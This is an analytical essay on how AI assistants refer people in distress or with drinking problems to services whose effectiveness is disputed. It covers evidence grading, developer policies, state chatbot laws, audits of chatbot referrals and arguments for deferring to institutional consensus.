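# How AI assistants should recommend organizations and treatments whose effectiveness is disputed

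## The question, and what it means for effectiveness to be disputed

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with drinking, depression, grief or thoughts of suicide. The assistants' answers usually include a referral to a named organization, service or kind of treatment. Common referrals are to Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a free fellowship of people trying to stay sober; the 988 Lifeline, the American phone, text and chat service for people in acute distress; and named therapies such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Researchers disagree about how well some of these work, so it is unclear what an assistant should tell someone who needs help now.

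A person might write that they have tried to stop drinking three times this year, that they can't, and that they want to know where to go. On the deference view, the assistant should give the referral that institutional consensus supports, without reassessing the evidence. Institutional consensus here means what official bodies, professional guidelines and established practice all recommend, whether or not the research supports it. The assistant would tell this person to see a doctor and try an AA meeting, and explain how to find one. On the evidence view, it should also report what research shows, including doubts and risks. It would explain what trials have and haven't established about AA, and mention that a doctor can prescribe medicines for alcohol problems. On the options view, it should present several acceptable services evenly and let the person choose. One trial protocol, *Telehealth-Delivered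 Mindfulness-Based Intervention*, does something similar for its comparison group, telling members about AA's online meetings, SMART Recovery and a site called InTheRooms in a single session.

Older chatbots tended to defer. In the sample answers in *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), both ChatGPT 3.5 turbo and ChatGPT 4 responded to a question about recovering from alcohol addiction by advising professional help or a support group "such as Alcoholics Anonymous". All three views allow an assistant to include the urgent warning that a heavy daily drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures and should talk to a doctor first.

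### Five disputes

People who disagree about whether an organization or treatment works are often arguing over different questions, and settling one may do little to settle the others.

One dispute is over whether a service works better than nothing. Callers to a crisis line may feel calmer at the end of the call than at the start, but acute distress also tends to ease on its own, so the change alone doesn't show how much the call helped.

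A service can pass that test and still be a worse choice than its alternatives. *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri, 2020) reviewed studies that mostly compared 12-step programmes with other treatments, such as CBT, or with variants of themselves. When such a study finds no difference between a 12-step programme and CBT, the programme did about as well as CBT. Reading that result as "no effect" confuses the two disputes.

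Effectiveness can also depend on the person. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. The surgery benefits patients who have symptoms and a narrowing of 70% to 99%, and appears to harm patients who have no symptoms and a narrowing under 30%. An average over both groups would describe neither group's result. AA's effectiveness could vary in a similar way, since its talk of a higher power attracts some people and puts others off.

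Claims about harm need separate evidence from claims about benefit. Schünemann and colleagues point out that randomized trials may detect frequent, minor side effects but fail to report rare events such as suicide attempts. A crisis line could calm nearly everyone who calls but occasionally send police to a caller who did not want them, a practice known as involuntary rescue. Someone could object to that practice without doubting that the line helps other callers.

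Finally, two people can agree on every number but disagree about the goal of treatment. AA aims at abstinence. The Alcohol Clinical Trials Initiative Workgroup (2025), in *Reductions in World Health Organization risk drinking levels*, observes that most people with alcohol use disorder do not seek treatment, because they do not want to abstain. In February 2025 the American drug regulator, the FDA (2025), accepted a fall of two levels on a scale of risky drinking as a main measure of success in trials of medicines for moderate to severe alcohol use disorder. A man who goes from a bottle of whisky a day to two glasses of wine a day is a success by this measure, but a failure in a trial that counts only abstinence. *FDA endorses drinking reductions as valid clinical endpoint* (2025), from CASAA, a research centre at the University of New Mexico, links such reductions to better sleep, lower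 blood pressure and health care costs up to 52% lower. These are associations, and people who manage to cut down may have been in better shape to begin with.

### Reading the evidence

That last worry is called selection bias, and an invented example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose 400 people ask a clinic for help with drinking, and 100 of them choose to go to a nearby mutual-help group, a free group run by its members for people with the same problem. A year later, 60 of the 100 who went are abstinent (60%), compared with 90 of the 300 who didn't go (30%). The group seems to have doubled the success rate.

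But suppose that 140 of the 400 were already determined to quit, and that determined people succeed 70% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, whether or not they join the group. If 80 determined people and 20 others joined, 56 of the determined people and 4 of the others would succeed, for a total of 60. Among the 300 who stayed away, 42 determined people and 48 others would succeed, for a total of 90. These are the same figures as before, even though the group had no effect.

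Real comparisons of this form are common. Vederhus and Kristensen (2006), in *High effectiveness of self-help programs after drug addiction therapy*, followed up 114 Norwegian patients who had started in self-help groups after treatment. Two years later, 81% of the regular participants had been abstinent for the previous six months, against 26% of those who no longer took part. The groups may have caused some of this gap, but we would also expect a gap if people who relapse stop going to meetings, so the study does not establish the claim in its title.

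A randomized trial takes the choice away from the participants. If the clinic tosses a coin for each of the 400, each half will contain about 70 determined people and 130 others. If the group is useless, about 75 of the 200 people in each half will be abstinent a year later, so the apparent doubling disappears. Any sizeable difference that remains in a well-run trial is hard to attribute to the participants' own choices.

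Now suppose that in a trial of a better group, 80 of the 200 people sent to it are abstinent after a year, compared with 60 of the 200 sent elsewhere. The risk ratio is the share of one group with an outcome divided by the share of the comparison group with it, here 40% divided by 30%, or 1.33. It is called a risk ratio even when the outcome is good. The absolute difference is 10 percentage points, so the clinic must send ten people to the group for one extra person to be abstinent. Among people with much worse prospects, the shares might be 4% and 3%. The ratio would still be 1.33, but the clinic would have to send a hundred people for one extra person to be abstinent. Reviews generally report ratios because, as Schünemann and colleagues explain, ratios tend to vary less from one population to the next. The absolute difference is more useful to someone deciding whether to give up their evenings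 to attend.

No trial measures an effect exactly. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the trial of 400 people, the interval around 1.33 runs from about 1.02 to 1.75, so the group probably helps, but the benefit could be tiny or large. If the trial had enrolled only 40 people, with 8 of 20 abstinent against 6 of 20, the ratio would still be 1.33. But the interval would run from about 0.57 to 3.14, which means the group might cut the chance of success by nearly half or triple it.

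A newspaper could report the small trial under a headline saying the group doesn't work. Altman and Bland (1995) wrote *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* to correct this mistake. The trial found no evidence of an effect, but it was too small to have much chance of finding any. Evidence of no effect would be, for example, a trial with two groups of 10,000 people in which 3,010 and 3,000 were abstinent, because the interval would rule out a difference of much more than one percentage point in either direction. Martin Burton, writing for the blog *Evidently Cochrane*, allows the words "does not work" in roughly that situation, when there is a large body of evidence, with many patients and no detectable difference.

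This confusion has misled medical researchers and doctors. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the calculations had called for 1,800. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached statistical significance, but the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the drugs' value because they had looked at the trials one at a time. An assistant can make the same error by telling someone that "studies haven't shown that this helps."

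Certainty of evidence is a graded judgment of how far to trust an estimate. The most widely used system, GRADE, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. According to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), high certainty means reviewers are "very confident" that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and moderate certainty means they think it probably does but may be substantially different. Randomized trials start at high, and other studies normally start at low because of selection bias and related problems. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, conflicting results, too little data, signs that unwelcome results went unpublished, or indirectness, which means that the studies tested something other than the thing in question.

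Two hypothetical reviews both report a ratio of 1.33. The first pools six sound trials with 4,000 people and consistent results, so its evidence can keep a rating of high certainty. The second has a single trial of 40 people, a third of whom dropped out. Its rating falls one level for the dropouts and another for the small sample, which leaves it at low certainty.

Evidence grades apply to individual outcomes, not to a service as a whole. Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri rated the evidence on unbroken abstinence at 12 months as high and the evidence on the percentage of sober days at the same point as very low. People can still dispute what highly graded evidence shows. Saitz, in *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?*, objects that the evidence is indirect because the trials behind that review tested twelve-step facilitation (TSF), professional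 counselling that prepares and encourages a person to attend AA, and not AA itself.

### Two kinds of consensus

Experts can agree that a service should be recommended without agreeing that it works, because a guideline panel still has to decide what to advise after it has graded the evidence. *GRADE guidelines 1* (Guyatt et al., 2011) describes its framework as suitable whether the evidence is of high or very low quality, which allows a panel to recommend something on weak evidence while acknowledging that the evidence is weak.

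Crisis lines are the clearest example. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes the research on their effectiveness as mixed, but says they are widely accepted across the mental health system, especially for urgent cases. Lawmakers in New York and California treat referrals to them as a safety measure for chatbots.

This can be a coherent and honest position. Suppose a panel thinks it equally likely that a free group helps five people in a hundred or nobody. The expected gain is two or three people per hundred, and each person gives up an evening. If the group does no harm, the panel can reasonably recommend it. The case is stronger when people have little access to other treatment. *User Perspectives on Conversational Agents for Preventive Alcohol Self-Help* reports that around one in six people with alcohol use disorder worldwide receive any treatment. For many of the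 rest, the realistic alternative to a free meeting is no help at all, so a trial that compares the meeting with CBT doesn't address the choice they face.

Doctors already reason this way. *Management of alcohol use disorder in patients with chronic liver disease* finds AA and similar groups especially appealing for these patients because the groups are easy to find, meet online and cost little or nothing, but it notes that the trial data do not specifically include such patients. According to NursingCenter's (2022) summary, the 2021 guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense lists active involvement in group programmes as "recommended" for people with alcohol use disorder and only "suggested" for people with drug use disorders, in both cases subject to preference and availability.

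These distinctions are easily lost in the answers people receive. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 language models to questions based on 19 short case descriptions. When the question was about therapy, 47% of the answers described an option as "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard", but they rarely cited a guideline body. A reader will take either phrase to mean that the therapy has been shown to work, though sometimes it reflects little more than agreement to recommend the therapy.

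### Why an assistant is unlike one doctor

A doctor who sends every heavy drinker to AA faces the same choice between the three views, but with smaller stakes. Suppose the doctor sees 50 such patients a year, and a different referral would have left one more in every hundred abstinent. The doctor's habit then results in one fewer abstinent patient every two years. If an assistant with the same habit had a million such users, 10,000 fewer would be abstinent. Doctors also differ from one another, so one may recommend a treatment that another overlooks, and patients who do badly with one doctor can try another.

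AI assistants from different developers often recommend the same treatment. Flathers and colleagues audited models from eight developers and found that, across the 17 conditions that called for treatment, the most recommended therapy appeared in a median of 84% of answers. Someone who seeks a second opinion from a rival product will therefore often get the same recommendation. Assistants differ more in how often they give out helpline numbers. Benson and colleagues tested eight models and found that four gave out these numbers far more often than the other four, which rarely did, so whether a person receives one depends on which assistant they use.

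The doctor also tends to find out how a referral turned out. A patient comes back and reports that the meeting was full of people twice their age, or that they have been sober since March, and the doctor adjusts the advice slightly for the next patient. This is poor evidence by the standards above, because the patients who return are not a random sample of those referred, but it can expose a plainly bad referral. The assistant's conversation usually ends once it has named the service, so it doesn't learn what happened and gives the next person the same answer.

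## What assistants recommend now, and the rules behind it

When an assistant suggests AA or 988, usually no one person has chosen that referral. It may come from the model's training text, its developer's rules, a banner the product adds, a partner's directory, or a legal duty. Different people control each of these sources, and almost none of them has to check whether the service works.

### Training and written rules

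A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so it picks up the associations in that text. People have recommended AA in pamphlets, newspapers, novels and letters since the 1930s. SMART Recovery, a secular mutual-help group, dates from the 1990s and presumably appears much less often. A model can therefore lean towards AA even if nobody at the company decided that it should. This tendency reflects how often people recommend AA, and it would be just as strong if AA worked badly but people kept recommending it.

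Developers then train the model further on answers that they or their raters prefer, which can strengthen or remove its tendency to recommend something. Developers seldom publish these examples, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributes to a given referral. Flathers and colleagues found that rival models recommended the same therapies. Training on the same public text would explain this, but so would a shared reliance on clinical guidelines.

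OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something different. The hard rules cover matters such as direct physical harm, and further principles protect users under 18. By this division, an answer to someone who is suicidal would probably fall at least partly under the hard rules. An answer about which support group to join for a drinking problem would mostly fall under the defaults, which include norms of truthfulness and objectivity.

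Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from across the company approve the final text. Contributors come from departments including research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications. This process is a reasonable way to settle what a model should do when values conflict, but it doesn't test whether a treatment works. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions. Even a carefully written rule about referrals might therefore take a while to affect the models' answers.

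### Banners and directories

The Model Spec describes the model, but people use a product that adds other layers to it. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message. The company can use it to tell the model which helpline to give, and can change the number the same day without retraining the model. Another layer is a crisis banner, which can appear regardless of what the model writes.

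Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes its banner in a published protocol on suicide and self-harm. The banner appears in the company's consumer app when automated systems find signs that a user may be thinking of suicide or self-harm, signs that a user wants to help someone else, or fiction in which suicide is a major theme. It leads to crisis services through a partner called ThroughLine. Users in the United States may get 988 (by call or text) and Crisis Text Line (by texting HOME to 741741), while users elsewhere go to an online directory of helplines in their region. Anthropic also trains Claude to refer people in distress to trained helpers and to encourage them to turn to people they trust, so someone may get one referral from the model and another from the banner.

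Anthropic thus decides when the banner appears, while ThroughLine presumably has a large say in which services it leads to. ThroughLine may check the services it lists, but Anthropic's protocol sets no standard of effectiveness for them. Anthropic calls its approach evidence-based, but the evidence it mentions is about how to respond to a person in crisis by reducing their isolation, helping them steady their emotions and making sure they feel heard. Although that evidence suggests a good helpline could help, it doesn't show that a particular line answers promptly or leaves its callers safer a week later. Anthropic also says it does not intend Claude to give treatment recommendations, so the protocol offers little guidance on what to tell someone choosing between AA and CBT.

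### What the law requires

By December 2026, New York, California and Hawaii had laws in force on crisis referrals by companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists nine more states whose laws take effect in 2027. All twelve laws require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thinking or self-harm and refer the user to crisis or mental health services.

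New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The statute bans providing an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). When the companion detects them, it must refer the user to 988, a crisis text line "or other appropriate crisis services". The section doesn't define "appropriate", so companies have considerable choice about which services to recommend. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

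California's law followed in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless the company running it maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis service providers, "including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". The company must publish details of the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

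The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) took effect on 14 July 2026. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to refer users to a suicide hotline, a crisis text line or another appropriate service, and to report their referral counts from 2028. Hawaii treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive trade practice but doesn't create a right for individuals to sue.

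Whether these laws apply to an ordinary assistant depends on each state's definition. California's covers any system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Hawaii's definition is narrower because the system must also ask unprompted questions about emotions, which a general assistant may rarely do.

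The Californian and Hawaiian statutes both require "evidence-based" methods, but only for recognizing users in danger. California requires such methods "for measuring suicidal ideation", and Hawaii extends the requirement to the risk of self-harm. Neither requires a company to have evidence for the service to which it sends those users. An operator could therefore satisfy the evidence requirement with a method that detected 95% of suicidal users, even if it sent all of them to a hotline that rarely picked up. A court might still ask whether such a hotline counted as a crisis service.

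Oregon's law comes closest to requiring a test of quality. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect in 2027, requires an AI companion to give a suicidal user the contact details and a link for 988. If the company identifies the user as under 25, the companion may instead name a "youthline", a peer-support service for young people accredited by the American Association of Suicidology. Accreditation means that an outside body has examined the service, which is more than other states require, but it doesn't establish whether callers do better. The law also requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the companion does if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral.

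Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) credits the organization and a coalition of other advocates with championing this law. Lines for Life runs YouthLine, Oregon's teen-to-teen crisis service. Its staff know a great deal about young people in distress, but they also have an interest in a law that sends people to services like theirs. In support of the law, its chief executive, Dwight Holton, cited a study linking the launch of 988 to fewer youth suicides. Legislators passed the bill about seven weeks before the study came out, so the published study can't have been their reason.

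*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to write such laws to exempt some of their key products.

One Californian bill would go further by prescribing what a chatbot tells people about crisis counselling. Under AB 1988, sponsored by Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a chatbot would respond to a first credible sign of crisis with a warning and the details of 988, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). It would add that many people feel relief after a short conversation with a trained crisis counsellor. After a second sign within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The California Legislature's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that the bill reached the state Senate in May 2026. The statement about relief may well be true,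 but it doesn't show that the conversation caused the relief, because distress often eases without a call. A law of this kind would require chatbots to follow the deference view and to mention one favourable finding without any of the doubts.

A second California law, which Eichen and Leong describe, will give children more specific protection from July 2027. Companies that allow child users will have to refer those in crisis to crisis services. When a company judges that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or else offer the child a direct route to 988 or a similar crisis line.

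The three laws in force require referrals only for suicide and self-harm. Tobey and colleagues note that several of the twelve also cover other emergencies, such as eating disorders or violence towards others. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii don't require a referral when someone asks where to get help with drinking but doesn't mention suicide. If the assistant names AA, it does so because of its training and the company's own instructions.

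### What researchers have measured

Researchers have tested assistants' answers, mostly with scripted questions or invented patients. In 2023 a team asked ChatGPT questions about addiction, violence, and mental and physical health. Gerbis reports in *AI assistants miss chances to refer people to crisis hotlines, resources* that only about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers named a specific resource, such as AA, the national suicide lifeline or the federal helpline for substance use.

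Later systems did better. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in which the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers dealing with self-harm, sexual assault or substance use in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose assistants failed to refer the teenager to appropriate resources in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. The two studies had different questions and methods, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

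The most detailed figures come from Benson and colleagues, who wrote 840 prompts based on two standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five wordings of each. For insomnia, the mildest complaint is "I've been tossing and turning in bed." Another language model judged whether each answer referred the person to a mental health professional, a doctor or a helpline. A team member trained in psychology checked 336 of the answers and mostly agreed with the model's judgments.

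All eight models referred people much more often when a prompt mentioned any symptom. Further increases in severity made less difference, and for some models no clear difference. The models differed most in how often they named a helpline. Four of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and small models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, rarely did.

This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because a quarter of the 840 prompts disclose no symptoms and only 15 express suicidal thoughts. A model that seldom gave a crisis number may have been right most of the time. On the 15 prompts that express suicidal thoughts, nearly every answer from every model included some referral. Claude Haiku 4.5, which rarely named a helpline overall, often recommended both a helpline and a mental health professional here. GPT-5-Mini always gave a helpline but rarely suggested a professional. The Llama, Qwen and OLMo models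 recommended professionals more often than helplines, which is harder to defend because a person in danger at night can call a helpline but will struggle to find a therapist.

Even when an answer contains a helpline number, the reader may stop before getting to it. On average, the number appeared 66% of the way through the answer. Gemma-3-12B, the most verbose model, generated an average of 885 words before the number. Nearly all the numbers were for the United States, England, Canada or Australia, although some answers included a question about where the person was.

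Benson and colleagues also found that an instruction unrelated to safety could remove a referral. When they used the system prompt to have models play popular characters from the role-playing site Character.AI, referrals fell by more than half for most models. Referrals fell significantly even for the most severe symptoms. A developer who wants a chatbot to stay in character may therefore reduce crisis referrals without realizing it.

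The team tested mostly small models, and it tested the two commercial ones in March 2026. It queried the models directly, so the results don't include any banner a consumer app might have added. Someone using Claude's app could have seen 988 even when the model's answer omitted it.

Tests on alcohol and drugs are better evidence of the kind of referral that a person trying to stop drinking would receive. In *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026) simulated seven days of conversation between a fictional drinker and each of seven chatbots, using 25 prompts derived from real Reddit posts. Four clinicians rated the transcripts. Empathy scored highest, at 4.6 out of 5, and quality of information lowest, at 2.7. The chatbots' overall averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, and those designed for behavioural health did no better than general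 ones. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of guidance that the clinicians considered inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate.

Morgan Decker and colleagues at Florida Atlantic University reached a more favorable verdict in a 2026 paper in *Drug and Alcohol Dependence*, which compared ChatGPT's answers on substance use with national guidelines. *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study. The team asked the GPT-5 version of ChatGPT 14 common questions, and pairs of raters, each made up of a student and an addiction specialist, graded the answers. They rated three answers excellent, eleven satisfactory with some elaboration needed, and none unsatisfactory.

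The grades do not show how much the answers left out. Asked about treatment, ChatGPT mentioned behavioural therapies and support groups but none of the medicines that the FDA has approved for alcohol use disorder. Asked where to find help, it suggested doctors, mental health professionals and anonymous support groups but left out the national helplines and treatment directories. Its answer about withdrawal omitted the warning that stopping alcohol or benzodiazepines suddenly can kill. A heavy daily drinker who planned to stop that evening would have needed that warning more than anything else in the answer. The raters could still grade the answer satisfactory because they reserved the lowest grade for incorrect or dangerously misleading information, and this answer was only incomplete.

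Most of these evaluations check whether a referral appears or whether clinicians approve of the answer, but neither shows whether the service helps. Benson and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat the frequency of referrals as a measure of quality. They drew their expectations from mental health first aid guidelines, which included a recommendation only if it was endorsed by at least 80% of each of two panels, one of practitioners and one of people who had lived with the condition. Decker's team also used official guidance as the benchmark. An assistant that scores well on such tests agrees with institutional consensus, and it would lose marks for disagreeing even if the consensus were wrong about a service.

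### When a listed service closes

The helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, shows how a referral can be correct and still fail the person who follows it. According to NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the helpline had run for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Contacts had more than doubled during the pandemic, and many of the people contacting it were suicidal or in some other emergency. The volunteers who answered most of them had no crisis training. Staff couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. An evaluator testing an assistant then would have given it credit for naming the helpline.

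In March 2023, four days after the helpline's staff formally told NEDA they had unionized, the charity told them it would close the service. Its leaders denied any connection and cited demand, legal liability and long waits. The helpline closed in May. NEDA intended people with eating disorders to use a chatbot called Tessa instead, which chose from a fixed set of replies and led users through a course on body image. Within weeks, NEDA also took down Tessa's page, and an official told NPR that the chatbot was being "updated".

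In a small study, college students who used Tessa had a larger drop in worries about weight and shape than a comparison group, both three and six months later. Tessa's developers had also published evidence of a serious fault. When one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, Tessa congratulated them. An assistant that looked only at the controlled study could reasonably have recommended Tessa. The evidence view has to include findings about harm and whether the service still exists.

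How quickly an assistant stops recommending a closed helpline depends on where the referral came from. A directory's editor can delete the entry the same day, and a company can rewrite its system prompt almost as quickly. A model that finished training before May 2023 would have learned from two decades of pages that listed NEDA's helpline number and none that reported the closure. Unless the product looked up current information or someone added a correction, the model could keep giving out the number for as long as people used it.

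## The case for deferring to institutional consensus

An assistant can find out whether NEDA's helpline is open by looking it up. It can't find out in the same way whether AA works well enough to recommend, because researchers who have read the same trials disagree. On the deference view, the assistant shouldn't try to settle that disagreement, for these reasons:

1. Someone who lacks the training to judge the evidence on a question will usually get closer to the truth by believing people who have studied it than by judging it alone.
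2. On which services to recommend, those people sit on guideline panels and in official bodies, and an outsider can identify them.
3. An assistant is no better placed than these bodies to judge the evidence.
4. Their recommendations take account of access, cost and safety as well as trial results.
5. A person in trouble needs a clear next step more than an account of the research.
6. An assistant should therefore give the referral that institutional consensus supports, without reopening the evidence.

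Premises 1 to 3 are about what the assistant should believe, while premises 4 and 5 are about what it should tell people. Someone could accept either group and reject the other.

### Believing without holding the evidence

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a doctor has evidence for a claim, and a patient has good reason to think the doctor has made the necessary inquiries, the patient has good reason to believe the claim. The patient's reasons are about the doctor's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim. The patient may also rely on someone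 who relies on someone else, but the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient can ask other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good, but that only means relying on more doctors. The patient can also raise objections, but only someone with the training can tell whether an objection matters. Hardwig advises against reading up on an illness and then diagnosing oneself. Experts depend on one another too. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Matheson (2022) describes the conflict behind this argument in *Why Think for Yourself?*. Thinking for oneself seems to be part of a healthy intellectual life, but anyone who cares about the answer should take the best route to it, which is usually to ask someone else.

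It is less clear that an assistant is a layperson. Hardwig's layperson has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess it and may not understand it, which poorly describes a system that can read every published trial of AA and explain the statistics. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) separates a field's primary questions, such as whether a treatment works, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who knows only the answers to the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense, and an assistant may well be that kind of expert. Panel members have usually also treated patients or run trials, and have argued with colleagues who did the same. Their advantage over assistants may shrink as models improve, so the case for deference would be weak if it depended on premise 3 alone.

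### Choosing whom to trust

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, a problem Hardwig mostly leaves aside. He lists five sources of evidence, and an assistant can use most of them.

One way to judge between experts is by their arguments. A layperson can't check most technical claims, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. An assistant can also read both sides in full and check some of the claims, as in the dispute over whether trials of twelve-step facilitation are evidence about Alcoholics Anonymous. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating, and confident prose could mislead an assistant too.

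The number of experts on each side is also evidence. An assistant can count guidelines faster than a patient can, but the count is weak evidence if the panels copied one another.

A layperson can also judge experts by their credentials and other signs of how their peers rate them. An assistant can check who accredits a crisis service or who appointed a guideline panel. But credentials show mainly that established members of a field approve of someone. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials. If Dawes was right, an assistant should give credentials less weight in mental health than in other branches of medicine.

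Interests and biases are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant can look up who paid for a guideline and whether its authors run the service they recommend. The assistant's developer also has interests. If it is worried about lawsuits, it may favour the standard referral because that is the easiest to defend.

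Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. A car owner can also see whether a repair worked. Treatment for drinking is harder to check, because some people recover without help and others relapse after good care. An assistant can at least check whether later trials supported an institution's earlier advice. The record is mixed. For example, experts once widely recommended debriefing people after a trauma, but later reversed that advice.

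An assistant can therefore identify trustworthy panels better than most patients can, which supports premise 2. This also gives some reason to doubt premise 3, since an assistant that can judge panels this well may be able to judge some of the evidence too. But finding out who funded a panel is much easier than weighing thirty conflicting trials.

### From belief to advice

Even if an assistant could interpret the trials as well as a panel, the panel's advice might be better, because the treatment that does best in trials isn't always the best one to recommend. Suppose 40% of people who start a certain therapy become abstinent, compared with 30% of those who join a free group and 20% of those who do neither. The therapy is expensive and has a waiting list, so only 20 of every 100 people advised to try it start, while 60 of every 100 advised to join the group do so. If the rest do neither,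 recommending the group results in 26 abstinent people per 100 advised, and recommending the therapy results in 24. A panel that knows the local waiting lists can allow for this, though not every panel does.

Premise 5 is strongest in an emergency. The first aid guidelines that Benson and colleagues used in their tests advise helpers not to overwhelm a distressed person with information. Someone who is thinking of suicide tonight needs a number to call, and a paragraph on the quality of crisis-line research could get in the way. The premise is much weaker for someone who is comparing support groups and has time to read about the evidence.

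Letting one system interpret the research for everyone is also risky. Suppose any reader, human or AI, has a one-in-ten chance of misreading the studies of some treatment. If 1,000 doctors read them independently, about 100 will get them wrong. If a single model reads them instead, there is a one-in-ten chance that all its users get the same wrong answer. Deference concentrates errors too, since a mistaken guideline misleads the users of every assistant that follows it. But a guideline has named authors and usually a published rationale, so critics know what to challenge and whom to write to, while a model's misreading may go unnoticed for much longer.

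A shared standard also makes assistants easier to audit. Benson and colleagues could compare eight models because they had one set of guidelines to judge them by. If each model followed its own reading of the literature, an auditor would have to redo that reading before calling any answer wrong. The comparison still takes judgment. The guidelines were written for human helpers, and Benson and colleagues caution that their tests don't necessarily show whether a model complies with them.

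### How one consensus is made

Those guidelines come from researchers connected with Mental Health First Aid (MHFA), a programme that trains members of the public to help someone until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. The researchers use the Delphi method, a series of surveys in which experts rate proposals, see how others rated them, and rate the undecided ones again.

*Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* (2014) describes how Ross, Kelly and Jorm redeveloped guidelines for helping someone who is suicidal. They first collected existing advice, finding usable material on 66 of 205 websites, in five books and six training courses, and in four of 853 journal articles. They then turned this material into statements that each described a clear action, such as talking to the person in a private place.

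Two panels, one of 41 professionals and one of 35 advocates who had been suicidal themselves, then rated how important it was to include each statement. The researchers adopted a statement only if at least 80% of each panel called it essential or important. Statements that narrowly missed were rated again, after each panellist received a report comparing their own rating with the panels' ratings. After three rounds, 164 of 436 statements had passed, and 27 professionals and 21 advocates were still taking part.

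The 80% rule lets either panel veto a piece of advice, and the panels disagreed on some of it. Among the advocates, 76% wanted helpers to remind a suicidal person that they are loved and would be missed, but only 33% of the professionals agreed. The professionals were more in favor of asking how the person intended to die. Advice that passes both panels therefore has the approval of people who give help and people who have needed it.

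The rule can also leave gaps. None of the nine statements about removing dangerous items from a suicidal person passed, because the panels couldn't agree on when and how a helper should do this. In the original 2008 version, the panels endorsed only two statements on initial assistance. The researchers thought this was too little and wrote a paragraph themselves on the importance of involving professionals, so some of the advice to refer people onward didn't come from the vote.

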